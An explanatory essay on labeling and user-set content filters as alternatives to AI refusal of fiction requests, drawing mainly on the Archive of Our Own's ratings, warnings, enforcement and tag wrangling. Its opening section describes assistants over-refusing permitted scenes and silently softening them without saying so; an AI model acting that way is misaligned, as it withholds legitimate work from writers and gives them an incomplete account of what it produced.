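# Labeling and user-controlled filtering as alternatives to refusal for generated fiction

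## Refusal, labeling and filtering: what each does to a story

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests for stories. Many of the stories they decline would be acceptable on fan fiction sites, which host stories by fans about the characters and worlds of existing books, shows and games. These sites often handle difficult material by having authors state at the top what a story contains, so that readers can choose what they see. The Archive of Our Own (AO3) uses this system and holds about 18 million works.

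A *refusal* occurs when an assistant declines to write all or part of what the user asked for, or when separate software blocks the text after the assistant has written it. A *label* is information about a story's content that someone attaches for readers, such as a rating for its overall intensity, a warning about a particular kind of content, or a tag, which is a short keyword. A *filter* is a reader's instruction to hide works with certain labels, or to show only those works. A *content setting* is a stored choice about which themes an assistant may write for a user, and how explicitly. A filter can't identify a story's content unless the story is labeled. A content setting takes effect earlier than a filter, because it changes what the assistant writes.

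### One scene, four treatments

Suppose a novelist is writing about a civil war and asks an AI assistant to write the chapter in which militiamen kill a prisoner. She wants the killing described directly, because her narrator witnesses it and the rest of the book depends on what he saw.

The assistant may refuse to write the scene. The company behind it decided in general terms what to refuse when it wrote its rules and trained its model, but the writer finds out only by asking. Since no scene is produced, readers don't need a warning. She can reword the request, try another product or write the chapter herself. If the company's rules allow such scenes, this is what researchers call over-refusal.

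A softened version is harder to notice than an outright refusal. The assistant writes the chapter but moves the killing offstage, or ends as the militiamen lead the prisoner out of the room. This is a partial refusal, and it happens while the model is composing, so there is no separate step at which anyone could object. If the reply mentions the omission, the novelist knows that something was left out. Without a note, she and anyone who later reads the draft may mistake the omission for a pacing choice.

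With labeling, the assistant writes the killing as the novelist asked and puts a label for graphic violence above it. Readers can then decide whether to start the scene, knowing the kind of content but not the events. The novelist hardly needs the label, because she asked for the scene. It becomes useful when she shares the chapter with a co-author, a writing group or the readers of a website. A label would also help her if the model had added something to the scene that she didn't ask for, such as a sexual assault.

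The last possibility is that she allowed graphic violence in fiction in her account preferences months ago, and the assistant now writes the scene without comment. The company first decided which options to offer and to whom, and she later chose among them once, with no particular scene in mind. She knows roughly what range of material to expect, but nothing about this chapter beyond her own request. A product could sensibly offer both the setting and the label.

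Storychat (2026), a platform for AI storytelling and character chat, already has a setting of this kind. Its "Content Sensitivity Filter" is on by default for everyone. Adults can turn it off by flipping a switch and ticking a box to confirm that they are 18 or older and understand that breaking the rules may lead to a ban without warning. Users under 18 cannot turn it off, although a ticked box is weak evidence of age, and nobody can turn it off in the iPhone and Android apps. With the filter off, adults have access to themes that include dark and intense ones, but the site still bans pornographic content and any sexualization of minors. Despite its name, the feature is a content setting by the definitions above, because it governs what the model may write and does not sort through finished works.

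### Where a refusal comes from

Any exchange with an assistant involves three parties: the provider, the company that trains the model; the operator, the business that builds a product on it; and the user, the person typing. Sometimes one company is both provider and operator. A refusal the novelist receives may have any of three origins.

A refusal may come from the trained model. During training, the provider has the model produce many replies and rewards those that follow the provider's rules, including replies that decline. The model learns a tendency that is spread across billions of numerical values, with no list of banned topics that an engineer could edit, so it can write a scene when the request is worded one way and refuse the same scene when it is worded another.

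A refusal may come from the operator's instructions. Operators write a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation and users normally do not see. The system prompt for a school homework app might include an instruction to keep violence out of stories. Without that instruction, the same model in a product for novelists might write a violent chapter in full.

A refusal may also come from a classifier, a separate model that labels text, for example as "contains graphic violence". The provider or the operator runs the classifier on the request, the draft or both, and blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. If the classifier checks the draft, the assistant may have finished a whole chapter before a novelist gets an error message.

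Refusals caused by an operator's instructions, a classifier or the model's training can look much the same to the user, but replacing them with settings requires different changes. An operator can delete a line of instructions in a minute, and whoever runs a classifier can adjust its threshold nearly as fast. A learned tendency is harder to change, and a user's permission helps only if the model has been trained to respond to permissions. If a preferences page changes the instructions but leaves a strict classifier running, the user will still get refusals she thought she had switched off. The classifier is also the easiest component to adapt for labeling, since software that detects graphic violence in order to block a chapter can also be used to label one.

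### Why fans built their own archive

AO3's reliance on labels grew out of objections to how commercial websites treated fanworks. Its *Terms of Service FAQ* explains that the archive was founded partly in response to sites that removed fanworks they had previously allowed. It says companies often welcome fan fiction early on, when they need users, and prohibit some kinds of it later. *Fandom’s lighthouse in a sea of censorship*, Macy's essay for the free-speech group FIRE, gives examples. FanFiction.Net has purged adult stories despite having an "M" rating for mature work, and Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content disproportionately flagged art by Black creators while missing actual pornography. The FanFiction.Net purges show that a label protects a story only as far as the host's rules allow.

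Fans had grievances besides removal. Fanlore, a wiki that fans write about their own history, preserves the proposal that led to AO3. According to Fanlore's *An Archive Of One's Own*, a fan known as astolat posted it on LiveJournal, a blogging site, in May 2007, just after FanLib, a commercial site for fan fiction, was announced. A few weeks later, astolat (2007), in *Part I*, laid out a plan for a nonprofit organization under fan control, with a central fiction archive as one major project among potentially many. Around that time, LiveJournal was suspending journals in large numbers, an episode that fans call Strikethrough after the line through the suspended names. Disney bought FanLib in August 2008 and shut it almost immediately, when it had over 42,000 submissions and 25,000 members. According to Fanlore, the administrators gave members no reasons but provided a tool for saving copies.

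*An Archive of Their Own (CHI 2016)*, Fiesler's (2016) summary of a study of AO3's design, describes the archive as a response to communities, notably LiveJournal and FanLib, that felt unwelcoming or exploitative. These complaints are different, since a company can profit from unpaid writers without deleting any stories, and can close for business reasons unrelated to content. Fan ownership was a response to both, and AO3 describes the original wish as a space controlled by fans and free of commercial influence and content restrictions.

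The archive opened to a small group of testers in October 2008 and to the public in November 2009. AO3 (2017) counted 347 accounts and 6,598 works before the public opening. In early July 2026, AO3's front page listed 17,880,000 works, 11,140,000 users and more than 79,270 fandoms, the communities around a particular book, show or other source. AO3 (2026) noted in June that the last million accounts had taken four months. *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (Keaten, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives nearly 40 billion page views for 2025, or more than 100 million a day.

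The Organization for Transformative Works, a non-profit, runs AO3 on donations and doesn't sell advertising space or user data. Nobody screens stories before they appear, and volunteers examine a work only after someone reports it. The general policy, which Macy quotes, is that a fictional fanwork is welcome if it is legal to post in the United States.

Dependence on volunteers has drawbacks, as an outage in autumn 2026 showed. After a security incident, AO3 went offline on October 29 and came back on November 15, but user icons, imports and most download formats were still switched off on December 4 (Organization for Transformative Works, 2026). During the outage, readers pooled saved copies of stories in shared drives and on improvised mirror sites. *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026) reports that thousands of takedown requests were sent in response and that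 some writers planned to delete their work altogether. Authors post on AO3 on the understanding that they control the copy, including its labels and whether it stays up, and the mirrors took that control away.

### Wattpad's rules of 2026

Wattpad, a commercial site for original and fan fiction, updated its rules on explicit material in August 2026. *Readers Are Freaking Out Thinking Wattpad’s Updated Explicit Content Policy* (Parrish, 2026) reports that the site still allows sexual scenes between characters aged 18 or older, as long as the scenes support the story and are not its main purpose. The rules also exclude exploitation, coercion and non-consensual acts "that are glorified".

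How much of this was new is in dispute. Wattpad maintains that its stance has not changed, and Parrish rejects the popular description of the update as a ban on all sexual content. She objects to the "main purpose" test, which rules out a familiar type of fan fiction, the explicit piece with no plot, without making clear how much plot would be enough. Keisha D (2026), writing for an advocacy group, the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, makes the same complaint in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal* and expects writers to censor themselves. She also describes writers moving their stories to AO3 overnight, but gives no numbers. Writers were clearly alarmed, but the effect on Wattpad's catalog remains unknown. Wattpad had clearly tightened its rules earlier, in April 2024, when it raised the age of consent within stories to 18.

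Wattpad also has labels. Internet Matters, which advises parents on children's online safety, describes a "Mature" rating, a way to keep mature stories out of one's recommendations, and a list of tags that a reader can block. But an accurately labeled explicit story that would stay up on AO3 may still break Wattpad's rules. Parrish attributes this to money, since Wattpad sells subscriptions, has relationships with publishers and television producers, and relies on payment processors that have pressed other sites to drop legal sexual content. That is her inference, not Wattpad's explanation, but it fits the pattern that AO3's founders complained of.

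Asked about the prospect of new arrivals from Wattpad, AO3 said it had "no plans to change the content we allow" and that the number of reports against a work does not affect its decision (Parrish, 2026, *Archive Of Our Own Isn’t Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus*). Keaten mentions critics of the policy who warn about racism in fandom and about sexual content that minors can access.

### Hosting a story and generating one

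An archive like AO3 labels finished works by human authors, whereas an assistant writes the text itself, privately and on request. These differences affect how AO3's methods would apply to an assistant.

An author labeling a finished story knows what is in it. An assistant that labels a scene before writing it has to predict the contents, and a label added afterwards depends on the judgment of a classifier or the model itself. Readers of a public archive can catch and report a bad label, but a private conversation has no other readers to do this. However, the user of an assistant has usually asked for the content, so they already know much of what a warning would tell a stranger browsing an archive.

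In one respect, refusing to generate a story is milder than deleting a hosted one, because the writer loses nothing they have already written. But a provider has more responsibility for the story than a host does, because its own product wrote the sentences rather than merely storing what other people wrote. Someone could therefore consistently think that AO3 is right to host a given story and that a company should not generate it.

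Refusal in a fiction product serves several purposes at once, and a novelist whose request is refused cannot easily tell which one applied. Refusal spares people scenes they would rather not read, keeps some material away from children, and prevents text that the provider thinks nobody should have, whatever their age or preferences. It also protects the company from lawsuits, objections from payment partners and bad publicity. AO3, which has millions of readers, uses labels and filters for the first purpose. Which of the others could labels and content settings serve in place of refusal when the writer is a machine?

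## Ratings and warnings on the Archive of Our Own

Authors who post a story on AO3 have to fill in a rating field and a warnings field. They may decline to be specific in either, as long as they mark that choice with a label. Anything else they disclose, for instance in free-form tags, is voluntary.

### Five ratings and one enforced boundary

AO3 defines the ratings in the FAQ to its terms of service:

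| Rating | What the work may contain | Adult-content notice |
|---|---|---|
| General Audiences | Content suitable for all ages | No |
| Teen and Up Audiences | Content that may be inappropriate for children under 13 | No |
| Mature | Adult themes such as sex and violence, less graphic than in Explicit works | Yes |
| Explicit | Detailed sex scenes, graphic violence or other explicit adult themes | Yes |
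| Not Rated | Anything from the mildest content to the most explicit | Yes |

"Not Rated" means that the author has declined to specify a rating, so the reader must assume that the work may contain anything. It is also the default for authors who don't choose a rating.

AO3's volunteer Policy & Abuse committee enforces the site's terms. According to AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (May 2025), the committee divides the ratings into two tiers, with General and Teen in one and Mature, Explicit and Not Rated in the other, and enforces only the boundary between them. Authors may not use General or Teen for a work with graphic sex, violence or gore, but they can choose any rating within the appropriate tier. A reader can therefore expect a Teen story to contain nothing graphic, while the difference between Mature and Explicit depends on the author.

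The committee never orders an author to lower a rating. It also applies the same standard regardless of the characters' genders. According to AO3, other sites have treated a romance between two women as more adult than an equivalent romance between a man and a woman, and have required a higher rating or removed the story.

When a reader clicks on a work in the upper tier, a banner warns that it may contain adult content, and the reader must select "Yes, Continue" to open it. The banner is on by default for new accounts, but registered users can turn it off. Visitors without an account must also agree before reading such a work, but they can open General and Teen works directly. The click records the reader's agreement but does not verify their age.

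### Four warnings and two other labels

Ratings and warnings cannot replace each other. A story might be rated Explicit for a long torture scene or for detailed consensual sex, and a story rated Teen can carry a warning for a character's death.

The warning field has six options. There is no default, and an author must choose at least one before posting. Four of the options name specific content:

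- **Graphic Depictions of Violence** covers gore or graphic violence that the work shows directly.
- **Major Character Death** applies when a character with a significant presence in the work dies and stays dead. Importance in the original book or show is irrelevant. A character with a single line on television can be the major character of a story about his own funeral.
- **Rape/Non-Con** covers sexual activity, shown directly, in which a character is clearly unwilling or forced. A passing reference doesn't require the warning, and authors decide for themselves about scenes of doubtful consent.
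- **Underage Sex** covers depictions or descriptions of sexual activity involving characters under 18, whatever the age of consent in the story's setting or the reader's country. Kissing and offscreen activity don't count. If nothing in a story indicates that a character is under 18, the committee assumes that the character is an adult.

"Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" is the non-specific label for this field. It means the work may contain any of the four kinds of content. An author might use it to avoid revealing a plot twist, or because she isn't sure whether a scene requires a warning.

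"No Archive Warnings Apply", used alone, means that the work contains none of the four warning subjects in any detail. The work may still refer to them briefly or include other upsetting material. AO3 (2009) cautioned that this label does not make a story "safe".

Authors can select several options at once, even ones that seem contradictory. On AO3, every other label in the field overrides "No Archive Warnings Apply". If it appears beside "Major Character Death", a major character may die. Some authors use this pair to emphasize that the death is the only thing they need to warn about. If it appears beside the opt-out label, any of the four kinds of content may be present. A reader who searches for works labeled "No Archive Warnings Apply" can therefore still find a story with a warning, so excluding the unwanted warnings is more reliable.

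An author can also combine the opt-out with a specific warning. If a story contains both a rape and a death, the author can warn about the rape and use the opt-out to keep the death a surprise.

### How the committee interprets labels

A rating or warning on AO3 means that a story may contain the labeled material, not that it must. An author can rate a gentle domestic story Explicit or warn about a death that never happens, and the committee will not make her remove either label. Authors therefore face no penalty for overwarning, though some readers will filter out a story they would have enjoyed.

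The committee defers to the author in borderline cases, such as whether a short passage depicts such content or only refers to it, or whether an ambiguous ending counts as a death. AO3 doesn't require a death warning for a character who becomes a vampire but still thinks and acts much as before. The committee steps in only when a work clearly depicts one of the four kinds of content and has neither the matching warning nor the opt-out.

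Ratings and warnings only have to cover the text already posted. An author who announces that a later chapter will be explicit can keep a General rating until she posts that chapter. Similarly, a work tagged as ending with a character's death doesn't need the death warning until the death is posted. If the character returns in a later chapter, the work needs no warning once that chapter is online. If the character returns only in a sequel, the first work still needs the warning, because the labels apply to individual works, not to series.

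An author can't meet the warning requirement with a free-form tag. If her story contains a rape scene and she tags it "rape", she must still select the official warning or opt out of warnings.

### Reports and corrections

Since nobody screens works before they appear, enforcement depends on readers' reports. Volunteers, not software, assess each report. AO3 asks people who report a story to say exactly where the problem is, preferably with a short quotation that volunteers can search for. If someone reports an 80,000-word story and says only that it contains rape, a volunteer has to find the scene before the committee can act. If the volunteer can't find it easily, the committee will probably ask for details, and it will close the report if none arrive.

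When the committee confirms that a label is missing, it emails the author and asks her to correct it. If she doesn't, the committee changes the rating to "Not Rated" or adds "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", leaving any existing warnings in place. The author could have chosen these same non-specific labels at the start. They give readers a reliable signal for caution, but readers don't learn what the story contains.

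AO3 says it never deletes works for insufficient ratings or warnings, but its *Content Policy* lets administrators hide a work over inaccurate labels. Penalties against accounts are rare and mostly fall on authors who undo the committee's changes or mislabel works repeatedly. Authors can appeal, and under the *Terms of Service* an administrator from the same committee who was not involved in the original decision reviews the case.

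A report to the committee can take several months to process, and in that time a mislabeled story can reach many readers. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), AO3's parent body, publishes monthly figures for the committee's tickets, which cover every kind of complaint, from harassment to mislabeling. OTW (2026) counted 5,674 tickets in February, more than 2,000 fewer than in January, and reported that the backlog had shrunk for the first time since 2024. The committee received another 4,814 in May.

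AO3 acknowledges that incorrect ratings and missing warnings are a problem, but it asks readers not to search for them because such searches produce many duplicate reports. The number of complaints can't show how many works are mislabeled, because it depends on who reads a story and whether they report it.

### A surprise death and one explicit chapter

A hypothetical ten-chapter story follows two sisters who run a lighthouse. Most of it would suit any reader, but chapter six contains a detailed sex scene between adults, and in chapter ten the younger sister drowns without any foreshadowing. The author wants the drowning to shock readers.

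AO3 doesn't allow separate ratings for individual chapters, so a work's rating has to cover its most intense content. That rules out General and Teen here. The author may choose Mature, Explicit or Not Rated. Suppose she chooses Explicit, which is the most informative for this scene.

For the death, she can select "Major Character Death" or the opt-out. The specific warning would give away that someone dies, so she opts out. Her readers know that the story may contain explicit material and any of the four kinds of content, but they can't tell that it contains no rape. She could add a note to reassure them, but AO3's position is that readers of an opt-out work proceed at their own risk, regardless of its other tags.

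AO3 lets readers who dislike spoilers hide warning labels in their preferences without hiding the works themselves. Readers who do this wouldn't have seen a death warning, so she might reasonably wonder whether the opt-out was necessary, but she can't ensure that everyone uses this preference.

If she posts one chapter a week, "General Audiences" and "No Archive Warnings Apply" would both be correct for the first five weeks. She would have to raise the rating with chapter six and change the warning label with chapter ten, the last. Regular readers might notice the new label and guess that something terrible was about to happen. Because labels mean "may contain", she can avoid this by using the opt-out from the first week, but this would put off some readers long before there is anything to warn about.

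Suppose a writer finishes a story but leaves its original rating and warnings, which no longer fit, and a reader reports it. The Archive's Policy & Abuse committee emails her to ask that she correct both. If she ignores the email, the committee changes the rating to "Not Rated" and adds the label for opting out of warnings, but leaves every chapter online.

### What the opt-out costs cautious readers

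A reader who wants to avoid graphic violence has to exclude works with the opt-out label as well as works with the violence warning, because an author can meet the requirement for a violent story by opting out. In a June post about offensive content, AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) likewise includes the opt-out label in the list of warnings that a reader can exclude.

An invented catalog of 1,000 works illustrates the drawback of letting authors opt out of specific warnings. Of the 100 works that contain graphic violence, 60 carry the specific warning and 40 carry the opt-out label. Another 200 works contain no graphic violence but carry the opt-out label, perhaps because the author was hiding a character's death or dislikes warnings in general. The remaining 700 contain no graphic violence and carry neither label.

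| Labels the reader excludes | Works shown | Violent works still shown | Nonviolent works hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Graphic Depictions of Violence | 940 | 40 | 0 |
| Graphic Depictions of Violence and the opt-out label | 700 | 0 | 200 |

A reader who excludes only works with the specific warning will still see 40% of the violent works. If she also excludes works with the opt-out label, she will see none of them, but she will lose 200 of the 900 nonviolent works (22%), which is five for every additional violent work hidden.

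The ratio depends on the share of opt-out works that contain what the reader wants to avoid. If that share is *p*, she loses (1 − *p*)/*p* acceptable works for each unwanted one she avoids. In the example, *p* is 40/240, or one in six, so she loses five. If only 4 of the 240 were violent, she would lose 59. A reader who merely finds gore unpleasant might then accept the small risk, while someone who badly needs to avoid it would still have to exclude all 240.

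Ratings work the same way. A reader who wants to avoid explicit material has to exclude Mature, Explicit and Not Rated, which also hides every mild story whose author never picked a rating. Even the strictest filter depends on honest labeling. If ten of the 700 remaining works were violent and mislabeled, she would still see all ten until somebody reported them.

Authors who opt out of warnings can also lose readers. AO3 told them in 2009 that readers who absolutely must know about the four kinds of content might avoid their stories. In return, authors can keep that content secret. An AI assistant has no comparable reason to be vague with a user who wants to know what is in a scene. If it put a catch-all warning on every scene it was unsure about, cautious users would miss stories they would have found acceptable, as AO3's readers do.

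### Why there are only four warnings

In its 2009 post, AO3 gave practical, historical and technical reasons for limiting its mandatory warnings to four, but said the decisive one was enforceability. Authors can invent any number of voluntary warnings, and volunteers can't vouch for the accuracy of all of them. In 2025 AO3 described the choice as a balance between the content users most often wanted warnings for and what a small volunteer team could enforce consistently.

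Dubious consent is an example of this limit. AO3 said in 2009 that it was probably the additional warning users requested most. The organization discussed it many times and decided against adding it, because the term by definition describes unclear situations, and it was not comfortable penalizing an author over a disagreement about whether her story fit. It encouraged authors to warn voluntarily, reasoning that they usually know when the term applies.

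In the same post, AO3 abolished a second opt-out label, "Choose Not To Warn for Some Content". The label was meant to give authors more flexibility, but users found it too confusing. AO3 merged it into the single opt-out that exists today, which is less precise but easier to understand.

The short list of compulsory warnings does not cover incest between adults, racist abuse or eating disorders, although the rating must still reflect any graphic content. A reader who wants to avoid these subjects relies on what authors volunteer in their tags, summaries and notes. She can also check other readers' public bookmarks, some of which include tags and cautions.

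### The 2024 renaming and the terms in 2026

AO3 (2024) renamed one of its four warnings from "Underage" to "Underage Sex" as part of an update meant to make its rules clearer. The new name makes clear that the warning is about sexual content, not simply young characters. AO3 said the warning's meaning and enforcement had not changed. Its software relabeled every affected work automatically, and authors who disliked the new wording could switch to the opt-out. The OTW's board approved the updated terms on November 19, 2024, and they took effect the same day.

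On July 29, 2026, AO3's *Content Policy* (2026) had the same wording as the 2024 version, and AO3's *Terms of Service* (2026) still listed November 19, 2024 as the effective date. AO3 can amend these documents only after at least two weeks of public comment and a board vote.

According to OTW, the committee published updates to the accompanying FAQ in June 2026, including new answers about how to find out what AO3 permits. The Content Policy relies on the FAQ for the minimum criteria that each compulsory label must meet.

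### What AO3 bans

More than 15% of the complaints the committee receives each year are about content that users find offensive but that breaks no rule. If that share held in May 2026, it came to over 700 tickets that month. AO3 lists the usual targets: fiction about taboo subjects or crimes, fiction that contains or promotes offensive viewpoints, unflattering or explicit stories about real people, and explicit works based on books or shows whose creators object to them. The committee leaves these works up if they comply with the other rules.

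The figure shows that labels don't satisfy everyone who objects to a story. Some of these people may have read an accurate warning and avoided the story but still want it removed, so the figure doesn't measure how many came across the content against their will.

Racism is the hardest case for AO3's approach. In May 2023 fans ran a two-week campaign called End OTW Racism, whose demands included a policy on abusive content. One example it cited was a story containing anti-Indigenous slurs, which the campaign said someone had written to lash out at fans of color. AO3 acknowledges that it hosts bigoted works, but argues that moderators on other platforms have often enforced hate speech rules disproportionately against minorities describing their own experience of racism. That is a serious reason to distrust broad bans, but it doesn't help a reader who finds abuse in a story that lacks a voluntary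 tag for it.

AO3 does prohibit a good deal, mostly on grounds other than a story's theme. AO3's policy excludes:

- posts that are not fanworks, as well as advertising and spam;
- plagiarism, and large excerpts of copyrighted works without permission;
- private information about other people, and impersonation;
- harassment, including threats, and content that advocates specific, real harm to real people;
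- sexually explicit or suggestive photographic or photorealistic images of real children, along with links to such images or instructions for obtaining them;
- malware, trade secrets and classified information.

AO3 allows stories and drawings that depict sexual activity involving characters under 18 if the author labels them properly, and it describes such fiction as generally legal in the United States. It bans photographic and photorealistic images of humans from these works, including innocuous and AI-generated images. AO3 chose this broad rule so that volunteers would not have to judge whether a picture was real or how old the person in it was.

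Context can also turn a permitted story into a violation. Fiction about a real person is not harassment in itself, even if the person dies in it, but the committee may treat a violent story as harassment if the author deliberately brings it to that person's attention, for example through AO3's gift feature.

User icons, the small pictures beside people's names, must be suitable for general audiences. AO3 bans genital nudity, explicit sexual activity and hate symbols in icons, although it allows properly labeled drawings of such nudity or sexual activity in works. Icons appear on profiles and next to comments, where no rating filter applies, so other users can't easily avoid them.

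## How volunteers organize tags and readers filter by them

A story's rating and the four compulsory warnings leave out most of what a reader might want to know, so authors on AO3 voluntarily add the rest in tags. They name the fandom, characters and relationships, then add any other keywords or remarks in their own words. Because authors describe the same thing differently, a filter that matched only exact wording would miss many relevant stories. Volunteers therefore link tags that mean the same thing, a process called tag wrangling, and a reader's filter then acts on the whole group.

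### From an author's phrase to a working filter

When an author uses a tag that nobody has used before, it goes into a queue, or "bin", for the volunteers, called wranglers, who look after that story's fandom. According to the Tag Wrangling committee's account (OTW, 2026), a wrangler first decides whether the tag belongs to one fandom, as "The Force" belongs to Star Wars, or names a general concept such as "planets". General concepts go into a category called No Fandom.

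A volunteer quoted in *Fandom, Folksonomies and Creativity* (Price, 2019) describes three things a wrangler can do with a tag. The wrangler can make it canonical, which makes it the standard form and puts it in the filter menus and in the suggestions authors see as they type. She can link it to an existing canonical tag as a synonym. Or she can leave it out of the filters if it is too idiosyncratic to help anyone else search.

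A tag for a character from the original book or show normally becomes canonical the first time an author uses it. For tags that describe general ideas, *Know the Difference*, by Nelson and Watson, describes a "Rule of 3", under which three different authors must use a tag before wranglers consider making it canonical, though the threshold varies with the size of the fandom.

In a simple example from AO3's page for prospective volunteers, an author types the relationship tag "Juvia Lockser/Lucy Heartfilia", and a wrangler links it to the existing "Lucy Heartfilia/Juvia Lockser" so that readers find both sets of stories together. The link applies to every later use of the tag. Wranglers discuss trickier cases as a group, such as how to separate tags about hurricanes from tags about the Hurricanes, a hockey team.

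Wranglers see only the tags, and they rarely open a work unless one of its tags puzzles them. They decide what a tag means, but nobody in this process checks whether it fits the story.

Canonical tags also form a hierarchy, in which a broad tag can have narrower subtags. A reader who excludes a tag also excludes its synonyms and subtags. In an example from AO3 (2025), excluding "Child Abuse" also hides works tagged "Abused Children" or "Canonical Child Abuse" (here "canonical" means that the abuse is part of the original book or show).

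Imagine five stories in which a father mistreats his son. Three each carry a different one of the tags just mentioned, so the filter hides them. The fourth author's only tag on the subject was "his dad is the worst", which a wrangler left unlinked as a passing remark. The fifth author didn't tag the subject at all. The last two stories stay on the reader's list, and neither author has broken a rule unless the story also contains something covered by a compulsory warning.

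When volunteers link a tag to a canonical one, the author's original wording still appears beside the story. Nelson and Watson found "a body swap with a twist" and "attempted body swap" linked to the canonical tag "Body Swap". A reader who excludes "Body Swap" also filters out the story where the swap was only attempted, though she might not have minded it. AO3's guidelines discourage wranglers from merging specific tags into general ones, and from treating tags about people's identities as synonyms, because authors may intend the distinction.

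### Fixed vocabularies, unmanaged tags and AO3's compromise

A folksonomy is a collection of tags that users invent themselves. *Curated Folksonomies* (Bullard, 2018) calls one "curated" when people then combine synonyms, separate the different meanings of a single tag, or both. Curation is meant to improve *recall*, the share of relevant works that a search finds, and *precision*, the share of the works found that are relevant. When a reader filters out a subject, poor recall lets unwanted stories through, and poor precision removes stories she would have liked.

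The traditional alternative is a fixed vocabulary, such as a library's list of subject headings, which experts design in advance and trained staff apply. Bullard calls this the gold standard of the field, but it is expensive and adds new subjects too slowly for a site that grows by thousands of stories a day. Unmanaged tags cost almost nothing and can cover new subjects immediately, but they treat "truck" and "trucks" as separate subjects and use "orange" for both the fruit and the color.

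| | Fixed vocabulary | Unmanaged tags | AO3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the words | Experts, in advance | Users | Users; volunteers link the words afterwards |
| Two words for one thing | One official term | Separate results | One set of results |
| One word for two things | Separate terms | Mixed results | Volunteers separate them |
| A new subject | Waits for a revision | Usable at once | Visible at once, but the filter waits for a wrangler |
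| Main cost | Expert design and trained staff | Unreliable searches | Continuous volunteer labor |

Other sites curate their tags differently. On LibraryThing, where people catalog their books, any member can propose merging two tags and vote on the proposal. Members merge "wwii" with "world war two" but keep "LGBT" and "GLBT" apart, because people use them for different books. Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, lets only users with a high reputation score do this, and it replaces the original wording with the preferred term. On AO3, the work is done by volunteers the site has selected and trained, who don't vote and have considerable freedom in their own fandoms. Of the three sites, only AO3 arranges tags in a hierarchy, which allows a reader who excludes "Child Abuse" to exclude the narrower tags under it as well.

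AO3 could enforce more consistent tagging than it does. Nelson and Watson compare it with E-Hentai, a site hosting pirated erotic comics that gives each tag an official definition and sometimes a flowchart for telling similar tags apart. E-Hentai's users also vote on new tags and correct each other's labels. Its readers therefore have more reason to expect a tag to mean the same thing on every work. But uniform tagging requires rulings on unclear cases, and some of E-Hentai's are crude. For example, a lone character of ambiguous gender counts as female by default. AO3 lets authors say exactly what they mean in their tags, so its readers have to cope with more variety.

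Software could also group tags automatically. Bullard objects that automated grouping tends to favor the majority's usage and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for a harmful result. She takes these objections from general criticism of algorithms and didn't test a program against AO3's volunteers. She also leaves open whether curated folksonomies measurably improve precision and recall. Bullard makes a good case that AO3's design addresses real defects of tagging, but she doesn't report how often excluding a tag filters out the stories it should.

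### What readers can hide, and for how long

To exclude a tag, a reader opens a list of works and goes to the "Exclude" section of the filter menu. The menu offers the most common tags among those works, and she can type in others. She can exclude ratings and warnings there too.

She can also exclude a word or phrase by putting a minus sign in front of it in the search box. This removes works that have the phrase in their title, summary, tags, or opening or closing notes, so it can catch a tag that no wrangler has linked to anything. It doesn't search the story itself or the notes on individual chapters. It also ignores context, so excluding "child abuse" would hide a story whose summary says it contains no child abuse.

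Readers can also mute a user, which hides that person's works, bookmarks and comments. To hide a single work, a reader can use a site skin, which is code that changes how AO3 looks to one account. She has to copy the work's identification number from its web address into a line of code, so this is mostly useful for stories she has already come across.

In June 2025, AO3 told readers that it had no way to save a set of excluded tags, and that the filters reset whenever someone opens a new list or search. It suggested bookmarking a filtered results page in the browser, and said that readers might find third-party tools or site skin instructions for blocking a tag permanently. Muting does persist, but it applies to users rather than themes. Unless she sets up one of these workarounds, a reader who never wants to see stories about eating disorders has to exclude the subject again each time she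 browses a new fandom, and the stories reappear if she forgets.

A stored preference built into AO3 would clearly help this reader, and it wouldn't restrict any author. But someone who set it years ago might forget about it and never learn which works it was hiding.

### What researchers found in the tags

In April 2016, Price collected the tags that appeared alongside one romantic pairing, Rogue and Remy LeBeau from Marvel's *X-Men*. The sample had 8,182 tags with 4,368 distinct names. She then replaced each linked tag with its canonical form, which reduced the number of distinct names to 2,752. She sorted the tags in both versions of the sample by type, such as those that named a character, described the plot or expressed an opinion.

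The mix of types barely changed. Price concludes that the wranglers had generally preserved what authors meant rather than imposing their own vocabulary. Her figures show that merging removed 37% of the names and left 63%. She concludes from this that wranglers had processed 63% of the tags, but the figures don't show how many tags the volunteers had reviewed, because many of the remaining ones were canonical tags that a wrangler had approved.

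Some tags lost meaning when wranglers linked them to others. Fans use "loroki" for a romance between the Marvel characters Loki and Storm, but wranglers had made it a synonym of "Marvel", so readers couldn't exclude the pairing without excluding everything under "Marvel". Price found that such cases were a minority, though frequent enough to notice. Comparing the overall mix of tag types is a lenient test, because a character tag linked to the wrong character would still count as a character tag.

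Her sample also shows that authors use tags to talk to their readers. Alongside names and plot elements, she found remarks such as "this is how I vent" and "darcy and logan aren't normal". Wranglers can sometimes make these searchable, as when they linked "i make jokes" to "Jokes", but most are one-off comments that they leave alone. Such a remark may be more informative than any standard term to someone deciding whether to read a particular story, because it conveys the author's tone, but it is almost useless for filtering.

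In *Developing a working taxonomy for pan-fandom information behavior comparison*, Hill (2024) applied Price's categories to a different fandom. In March 2021, she collected 10,221 tags from the 1,000 most-viewed stories about Sam Carter and Jack O'Neill, a couple from the television series *Stargate SG-1*, excluding crossovers with other fandoms.

| | *X-Men* pairing (Price) | *Stargate* pairing (Hill) |
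|---|---|---|
| Stories | About 285 (Hill's estimate) | 1,000 |
| Tags collected | 8,182 | 10,221 |
| Distinct names | 4,368 | 1,873 |
| Tags that describe the story | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Mentions of other romantic pairings | 1,887 | 332 |

In both fandoms, authors mostly use tags to describe their stories, and jokes and asides fall within the remaining 7% to 11%. The *X-Men* authors used a far wider range of names and tagged many more pairings. Marvel has a much larger cast, and Price's sample included crossovers, so these differences may have little to do with the two communities' habits.

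*Stargate* authors also appeared to use more genre and warning tags, which would matter to cautious readers. But Hill had trouble telling what Price had counted as a warning. She first counted tags for explicit sex, drug use and violence as warnings, then moved them when she noticed that Price seemed to have reserved the category for AO3's official warnings. Only one person sorted each sample, so the apparent difference in warnings could easily come from the sorting. Hill also says her results can't be generalized to other fandoms.

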